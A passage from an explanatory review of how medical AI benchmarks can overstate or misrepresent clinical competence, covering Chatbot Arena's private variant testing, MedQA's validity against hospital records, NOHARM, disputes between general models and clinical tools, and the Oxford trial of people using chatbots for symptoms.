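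Selecting the best result can overstate performance even when researchers don't intend it to. Nananukul and Kejriwal had twelve models vote on each medical question. The full committee scored 88.0%, and the best single model scored 88.3%. The best committee of four scored 89.4%, but the researchers picked it from 495 possible committees by comparing their scores on the same questions. They disclose this and treat 89.4% as an upper limit, but someone could still quote it in a press release as the system's accuracy.

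### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10. The companies could see the results and withhold all but the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

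To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies differed by no more than their confidence intervals allowed. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two results is exploiting chance differences. Arena's other complaint is stronger. The paper's simulation suggested gains of around 100 points, and Arena pointed out that this number depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

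Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The best-of-$N$ formula gives roughly 14 points for equally good variants in even matches, so luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. Real variants can also differ in quality, and private testing then helps a company find the one that voters like best, which Arena considers a legitimate use of a benchmark. This is less reassuring for anyone who treats the rating as a measure of general ability, because a company can make many variants that differ mainly in style.

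Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place on Arena's leaderboard. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted for style.

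Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun had little involvement in the project.

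Arena has since changed its rules. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) marked the released model's rating as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The policy also promised a public list of retired models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the "preliminary" label to every model that had first appeared anonymously. A company that wants a rating at launch, before general release, must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

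These rules address the Llama 4 problem directly but do less about selection. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several variants and gives the results only to the company.

Arena can remove the excess that luck added to a rating by recalculating the rating from new votes alone. If it instead adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of that excess remains. Neither correction is possible on MedQA, because its 1,273 questions never change.

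### Settings that move the headline number

A developer with only one model can still choose which of many scores to report. Suppose a model's chances of solving the tasks in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model would solve 50% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 83% at least once and 17% every time. All three figures are accurate, but a hospital that gets one answer per patient would care most about the first and the last. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports all three measures together.

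Grading rules can also change scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, at first didn't accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". After it changed the rule, Llama 4 Scout's overall index rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50, The Decoder reports. Temperature can change the average score too. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. The model would score 67% at normal temperature. At temperature zero, it would always give its more likely answer and score 75%.

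Tools and computing budgets can have larger effects. Web search added 14.9 points to Tongyi Deep Research's MedMCQA score. Many current models also let users choose how long they reason, so a model's name alone no longer identifies which configuration was tested. Entries from October 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* therefore carry labels such as "High" or "Max".

Leaving out a benchmark is harder for readers to notice. In the table of leading medical models, GPT-5.6 Luna beats Qwen 3.7 Plus on MedBullets, loses to it on PubMedQA, and ties with it on the other two benchmarks. Each company could omit the benchmark its model lost and publish three true results in which its model does at least as well as its rival's.

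Comparing a model's score with rivals' published scores can also mislead, because the rivals may have used different settings. GPT-4, for example, scored 82.6% on MedQA with step-by-step reasoning and 78.6% without it. A table that listed these as the scores of two different models would show a significant lead for one of them, even though only the setting differed.

Developers often disclose such choices, but seldom prominently. In Meta's announcement, the only sign that the 1417 rating belonged to another model was the phrase "experimental chat version", in a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its price. A reader who knew the phrase mattered could have asked which version was available for download, but the rating and its confidence interval gave no reason to ask.

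### What error bars leave out

An error bar measures chance variation and assumes that the score would be right on average. Most of the faults in earlier sections break that assumption. Suppose that contamination adds two points to a model's score, roughly the upper estimate from the reconstruction test on medical questions. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the model's true accuracy about 81% of the time on MedBullets, but only about 11% of the time on MedQA. The interval is more misleading on MedQA because that benchmark has more questions, which narrow the interval without removing the two-point error.

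Repeating a test a hundred times makes the score more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by wrong answer keys or lenient judges. A paired comparison can cancel a fault that affects both models equally, such as an unanswerable question, but not contamination in one model's training data or an LLM judge's preference for its own answers.

The interval also relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. This assumption is mathematically convenient but false for MedQA, whose creators collected whatever exam questions they could find online. At best, the 1.2-point margin describes how a model would do on other exam questions from the same kinds of sources, not how it would respond to a patient's message to a chatbot.

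## Whether medical benchmarks measure clinical competence

A precise MedQA score is useful only if it reflects something that matters for patients. Psychologists have developed several ways to find out what a test measures.

### Evidence that a test measures what it should

Alaa and colleagues use the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from 1961, as an example to explain these methods. Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on whether its scores reflect how severe a person's depression is.

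Content evidence shows how well a test covers the subject it is meant to measure. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well, covered sleep and appetite only partly, and left out agitation. Someone checking a medical benchmark could likewise compare its mix of diseases and decisions with the mix in a hospital's records.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing test scores with outcomes outside the test. For example, researchers have examined whether answers to the questionnaire's item on suicide predict later suicide attempts. For a benchmark of diagnostic skill, the obvious outcome is how often a model correctly diagnoses real patients.

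Convergent evidence comes from comparing two tests of the same ability, whose scores should rise and fall together. If two diagnosis benchmarks rank the same models very differently, at least one is measuring something other than diagnostic ability. Discriminant evidence shows that scores don't correlate with unrelated abilities. A diagnosis benchmark would fail this check if its scores mostly reflected how much a model writes, just as a depression questionnaire would fail if its scores mostly reflected how well people read.

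The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all of this evidence bears on one question, whether a particular interpretation of the score is justified. On this view no test is valid in itself, so a MedQA score could be good evidence that a model remembers textbook facts but poor evidence that it can manage a patient.

Researchers have partly checked the medical licensing exam's validity for people by studying how doctors' scores relate to their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to language models. Doubt alone doesn't show that the exam is invalid for models, so they tried to test whether it is.

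### MedQA against hospital records

The researchers took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical center and retrieved 10 progress notes in which a doctor had named that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. Seven models then answered the questions and made the corresponding decisions for the real patients.

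The main measure was $\alpha$, a model's accuracy on the hospital cases that matched the questions it had answered correctly. If MedQA predicted real decisions perfectly, $\alpha$ would be close to 100%. Instead, $\alpha$ ranged from 29% to 56%, and Alaa and colleagues conclude that it was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on hospital cases.

Overall accuracy is a misleading comparison, though, because it already includes the cases in $\alpha$. It makes more sense to compare $\alpha$ with $\beta$, the accuracy on cases that matched questions the model got wrong. If $a$ is the MedQA score and $r$ the overall accuracy on hospital cases, then

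$$r = a\,\alpha + (1-a)\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{r-a\,\alpha}{1-a}$$

The last column of the table gives this estimate. It assumes that $r$ covers all the matched cases and weights every question equally. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MedQA ($a$) | Hospital cases ($r$) | After a right MedQA answer ($\alpha$) | After a wrong one ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
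| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Four of the seven models were at least two and a half times as likely to make a correct hospital decision when they had answered correctly on MedQA. MedQA results therefore predicted where those models would make mistakes, though this may be partly because some conditions are easy to recognize in any setting.

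Buyers mostly use MedQA to compare models, but in this experiment it didn't predict which model would do best on the hospital cases. The rank correlation between the two scores is close to zero. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the hospital cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, but the correlation is still only about 0.1 without GPT-4. Seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship between the scores.

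The general drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The hospital cases had no answer choices, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, removing the choices alone lowered newer models' accuracy by about 31 points. The matching was also crude. A question about diagnosing diabetes could match a note about a patient with a broken hip whose diabetes was already on record. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. They also measured GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA at 71%, well below the 78.6% to 90.2% that other teams have found, so their setup may have been unusually hard for the model.

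To compare their content, Alaa and colleagues sorted the MedQA questions and the hospital notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and used a program to pick out the medical concepts in each text. MedQA contained too much diagnosis and too little treatment compared with the notes. The notes also mentioned many more concepts, because exam writers leave out whatever the candidate doesn't need.

### The case for keeping exams

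A model that doesn't know which drugs are dangerous in pregnancy can't safely advise pregnant women, however well it talks to them. Exam knowledge is necessary for most medical jobs, so a low score is a good reason to reject a model. But exam knowledge isn't sufficient, so a model with a high score has only passed an early check.

Exams are also easy to run. Anyone can test a new model on MedQA within hours, using the same questions as everyone else. Measuring a model's effect on patients requires installing it in a hospital, which most researchers can't do. Alaa and colleagues accept this and expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare models. They add that simulated patients, a popular alternative, are also constructed tests that need validating. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results without sharing the records.

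This defence works less well when models score almost the same. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ten current models correctly answered between 311 and 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines.

### What benchmark makers check

Few benchmarks have evidence like the hospital comparison. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and 29 experts assessed the papers that introduced a suitable benchmark. The table shows how many of the benchmarks followed various practices.

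| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2 |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| Compares models with humans | 32.4 |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a third made the comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to criterion evidence. Definitions were often weak too, with 47.8% covering concepts that have no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness.

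Many benchmark makers also used questions that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues cite a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. MedQA has a similar bias toward patients with clear-cut cases.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52). The review also covers all subjects and stops at 2024. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A language model proposed scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. By their count, 49 of the 56 did nothing about contamination, 37 lacked diverse or representative data, and 25 left safety and fairness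 out of their design. Half didn't follow any formal medical standard, such as the international codes for diseases, but that matters less, because a benchmark can test diagnosis well without them.

Both reviews assess how carefully people built and described their benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure validity from the scores themselves, using 4,395 models and 19 general reasoning tasks. The method treats each model's scores $b$ as the product of a few hidden abilities $c$, which depend partly on the model's number of parameters $n$:

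$$b = Lc + e, \qquad c = w\log n + u$$

Here $L$ describes how much each task draws on each ability, $w$ is how fast the abilities grow with model size, and $e$ and $u$ are what the equations leave unexplained. A standard analysis that left out model size found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this ability was largely a stand-in for size. The new method instead found three main abilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

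Adding model size may not explain the difference. Kearns also put the scores on a different scale, and doing that without adding size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). On average, the full method predicted scores on unseen tasks better than its best rival did, but the gain wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

None of the tasks was medical. A similar analysis could show that several medical benchmarks measure the same ability, but that ability might be skill at taking exams. Evidence from outside the benchmarks would be needed to show that it was clinical competence.

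### Benchmarks closer to practice

Some newer benchmarks replace exam questions with material that looks more like medical work. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of health conversations in which the model must reply to the last message, and the replies are graded with a rubric. This tests skills that MedQA leaves out, such as asking for missing information. HealthBench Hard is a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, and many leading models scored zero on it when it came out.

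Realistic questions don't guarantee valid grading. In a published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that only a few physicians shaped the criteria for each HealthBench conversation and that OpenAI had probably used inside knowledge of the benchmark to develop its own models. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a complaint from OpenEvidence, whose AI tool searches medical literature to answer doctors' questions, that HealthBench marked one of its answers 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. Such a criterion might suit a request to draft an email, but it has little to do with medical judgment.

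MedHELM draws on real-world data and tasks. Alaa and colleagues point out that its makers still chose the tasks and the scoring, and that these choices need checking as much as those behind any other benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues built Med Evidence Bench, which can show how much the type of question affects scores. It contains the guideline questions that every model scored well on, 852 short cases that state the clinical question and supply the facts, and 365 real laboratory reports in which the model has to identify the problem without being told what it is. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria and linked every medical claim in them to a passage in a guideline or textbook. The ten models earned 29% to 66% of the available points on the short cases and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports.

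The models' rankings also differed between the two parts. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the short cases and first on the laboratory reports, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max went from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the two parts was 0.19. It should have been much higher if both parts measured the same ability to apply evidence, but with ten models the estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.51 to 0.73).

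On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for spotting relevant findings and only about 16% for recommending what to do next. They did equally badly at matching findings to evidence, but the scoring exaggerates that weakness because models could earn those points only by naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, which the prompt never asked for. A doctor who reached the right conclusion without citing a source would have lost the same points. No doctors took the test, so it's unclear what a good score would be.

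Answer length also affected the scores. When the team asked two models for shorter or longer answers, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for each extra 1,000 characters. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, so the increase isn't purely bias. But the benchmark partly measures how much a model writes, which is a problem of discriminant validity.

### NOHARM

Some medical errors do far more damage than others, but most benchmarks don't account for this. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark focused on harm. It uses electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's records.

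The team chose 100 cases from 4,356 consultations, across ten specialties including cardiology, neurology and dermatology. Physicians rewrote the cases to protect patients' identities, and specialists checked the rewritten versions, sometimes adding missing details. Each case has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The total is 1,100 cases, some of them private.

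For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in total across all cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that omitting the action could cause harm, and a rating of 3 or less means that taking it could. For a simple urinary infection, for example, prescribing a standard antibiotic would rate high and prescribing opioids would rate low. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action 1 or all three rated it 9.

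The model writes a free-text plan, and an LLM judge matches it to the list. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another ($\kappa$ of 0.80 and 0.78). The main score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Both give more weight to actions with graver consequences:

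$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A plan with only one excellent recommendation would have perfect precision and poor recall, so its $F_1$ would be low.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that, like OpenEvidence, search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test.

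Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better, but the stakes varied between cases. Doing nothing can only produce omissions, so in the other 63% of cases there was no action that all three raters considered vital. If four fifths of the worst system's failed cases involved an omission, it missed something vital in about 20 of every 37 cases where that was possible. By the same calculation, the figure for the best system is about 2 in 37.

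Whether an omission would hurt a real patient depends on how the doctor uses the answer. Wu and colleagues count harm as if the doctor would follow the plan and add nothing. The judge was also strict and often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a primary care doctor might arrange without being told. General models scored higher when the team prompted them to be more complete, so they could have given some of the missing advice.

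Med Evidence Bench shows a similar pattern with different cases and graders. The models rarely made the dangerous mistakes on its list, but they left out most of the recommendations that physicians wanted. This agreement makes it more likely that incomplete advice is a real weakness, even if the strict graders exaggerate it. An exam like MedQA can't measure this weakness, because a model that only has to pick one option can't give an incomplete answer.

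### Do specialised tools beat general models?

On NOHARM, the four clinical tools had the lowest severe-error rates, and as a group they outscored the four best general models with every type of prompt. In the same month, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The clinical tools they tested were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Wu and colleagues' main account doesn't name its four tools, so the two studies may not have tested the same products.

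The first version of the Vishwanath study used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, with one OpenAI model as the judge. Reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on both benchmarks, and that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the judge and one of the leading models tested. The team responded with a panel of three judges and a new test. *Nature Medicine* published the revised paper on June 12, 2026, as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

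The new test used 100 questions that staff at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them. The *Peer Review File* gives averages of 3.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.54 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

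Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging data contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had followed disclosure rules. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the test because the team had published only sample questions.

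Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenEvidence first. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

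The researchers don't work for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the task, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The company's lead was smaller among physicians without accounts.

The table shows how the tests with realistic questions differ. An API lets a program, rather than a person using a browser, send questions to a system.

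| Test | Source of questions | Grading | Access to clinical tools | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Consultations with specialists | LLM judge, using specialists' ratings | API | Clinical tools |
| NYU questions | Hospital staff using GPT | Clinicians score each answer | Browser | General models |
| OpenEvidence questions | Doctors using OpenEvidence | Physicians compare two answers | API | OpenEvidence |
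| Med Evidence Bench, laboratory reports | Chinese hospital records | LLM judge, using physicians' criteria | Browser (OpenEvidence) | OpenEvidence |

Contamination can't explain the disagreement, because the general models also won on the NYU questions, which had never been public. It may have raised their MedQA scores, but probably by a couple of points at most, judging by Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test. OpenEvidence also has weak grounds for dismissing exam questions, since Kucharski recalls that it once advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam.

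The source of the questions looks more important. In both studies that used doctors' own questions, the kind of system those doctors had chosen to ask performed best. People may go to OpenEvidence for a drug dose and to a general chatbot for a puzzling case, as one doctor told Spichak, and developers tune their products to the questions they receive.

This can't be the whole explanation either, because both studies also used HealthBench. The general models beat OpenEvidence on it in the *Nature Medicine* study, while in Feng and colleagues' study OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 14.1 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The studies tested different versions of the systems and graded the answers differently. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the three general models being tested were also the three judges, so each helped to grade its own answers. In Feng and colleagues' study,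 physicians chose whichever answer they thought more accurate, without fixed criteria.

The way a tool is accessed may also affect its results. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand because they had no API for them. Wu and colleagues tested some products both by hand and through an API on part of NOHARM, and the manual results were worse every time, although they ran the two kinds of test on different dates. A tool can still do well through a browser, as OpenEvidence did when it ranked first on the laboratory reports.

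Some of the NYU gap may reflect the tools' clarity and refusals more than their medical knowledge. OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score is a plain average of the four qualities that clinicians rated, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which were correctness, completeness and safety. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If every refusal got the lowest possible mark, which is the extreme case, the answers UpToDate did give would have averaged about 3.7, as good as the best general model's. A hospital might prefer a tool that declines to answer when it lacks a good source, or might object to getting no answer to about a fifth of its questions.

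Researchers could separate these explanations by putting both hospitals' and OpenEvidence users' questions to every system, through the browser and the API where both exist. The same physicians would then grade all the answers in both ways. This would show which systems' answers doctors prefer and for which questions, but not which answers lead to better care. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

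## What happens when people use the model

A patient who asks a language model about an illness has to describe it, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. MedQA and even the more realistic benchmarks leave that person out. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the whole process in the randomised trial led from Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

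### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home develops symptoms of a common condition. In one, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

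The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. It randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they normally used at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a disposition and named the conditions that had led them to it. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

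The team also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares those results with the results people got using the same models. All figures are percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
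| Model alone picks the best disposition | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| User picks the best disposition | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that its members succeeded at most about 48% of the time.

None of the three groups using models differed significantly from the control group on dispositions. Across all four groups, people chose the correct disposition 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on each comparison is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

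The models' own advice was part of the problem. Given the full scenario, they chose the best disposition only 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who relayed every detail and followed the advice would still have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten. A benchmark that tested only diagnosis would not have revealed this, because the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the same scenarios.

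Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that consulting a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the replies in the trial were dangerous, but on average people who used a model chose what care to seek about as well as people who searched the web. The trial is therefore better evidence that the models didn't help people than that they made their decisions worse.

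### Where the right answers got lost

Some of the loss happened because users left out necessary information. The team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of that information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

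Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the right diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. The paper uses "preformulation gap" to mean the difference between what a patient first says and the orderly case that a benchmark supplies.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another told a user to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. GPT-4o advised one person with the headache scenario to lie down in a dark room and another to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which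 is an important clue to a bleed. The advice to rest was still unsafe, because the first person had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can mean meningitis.

Users also often left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one. So at most about half of the conversations with a correct suggestion ended in a correct answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

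These figures suggest that better questioning wouldn't be enough. If users had told the models everything, the models might have mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. If users had then adopted it only half the time, as before, about 48% of their answers would have been correct, roughly the same as in the control group.

The scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and a model asked to name every relevant condition may list many more than a person does. If each condition named had an independent 34% chance of being on the doctors' list, an answer with one condition would be correct 34% of the time, and an answer with five would be correct 87% of the time. This doesn't explain why people using models did worse than the control group, since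 both groups were scored by the same rule.

### What MedQA and simulated patients missed

To see whether a benchmark could have predicted these results, the team tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, scoring above 60%. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across scenarios, the MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results.

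The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. The tinnitus scenario had only six questions and the brain bleed scenario had ten, and a score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points. Scores that noisy would hide a moderate correlation. The team also added this comparison after registering its plan for the trial.

A popular way to make benchmarks more realistic is to have a second language model play the patient. The team gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best disposition in 57.3%, both well above the human results.

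Simulated patients and people also made mistakes on different scenarios. For each model, the team fitted a line predicting human accuracy on a scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for dispositions and −0.17 to −0.01 for conditions, so a developer couldn't have used the simulation to find the scenarios where people would struggle.

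One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the disposition. Real users varied far more. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later. A simulation with more varied instructions might come closer to this range of behavior, but its makers would have to compare it with real users to find out.

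### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The participants weren't ill and earned little for taking part, so they may have put less effort into the conversation than a worried patient would. They also worked from a written scenario, while a real patient can answer questions about details the scenario leaves out. On the other hand, real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have their symptoms written out for them.

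The choice of control group also affects the result. The trial measured what a model adds for people who can already search the web, and someone without a good source of health information might gain more. Such a control group would be hard to find today, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer first, a feature that was still in limited use in 2024.

The closest test with a newer model used SymptomAI, a research chatbot that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues report on 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to the chatbot through the Fitbit app. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One was close to an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to say. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

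The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the ordinary one. This comparison covers users who later reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional and whose conversations clinicians reviewed. An answer counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among the first five on the list. The two versions that followed standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy, and the two that made up their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than SymptomAI, but they could not ask questions of their own.

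This is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the necessary information from people, which was the first point of failure in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues didn't measure the second, because they scored the chatbot's list and not the user's conclusion or choice of care. They had no control group without AI, and only 1,228 users, about 9%, reported a diagnosis to check against. The gap between how well a model does alone and how well its users decide may have narrowed since 2024, but SymptomAI can't show whether it has. Neither study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers.

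### Doctors with AI help

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that AI helps doctors, though they should find it easier to tell a model what matters and to judge its reply. In one study cited by Bean and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and they did worse than the AI alone either way.

Wu and colleagues tested this with NOHARM, their benchmark of consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. They recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States, each of whom wrote plans for six cases. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including AI. The order varied between physicians, and their plans were scored in the same way as the models' plans.

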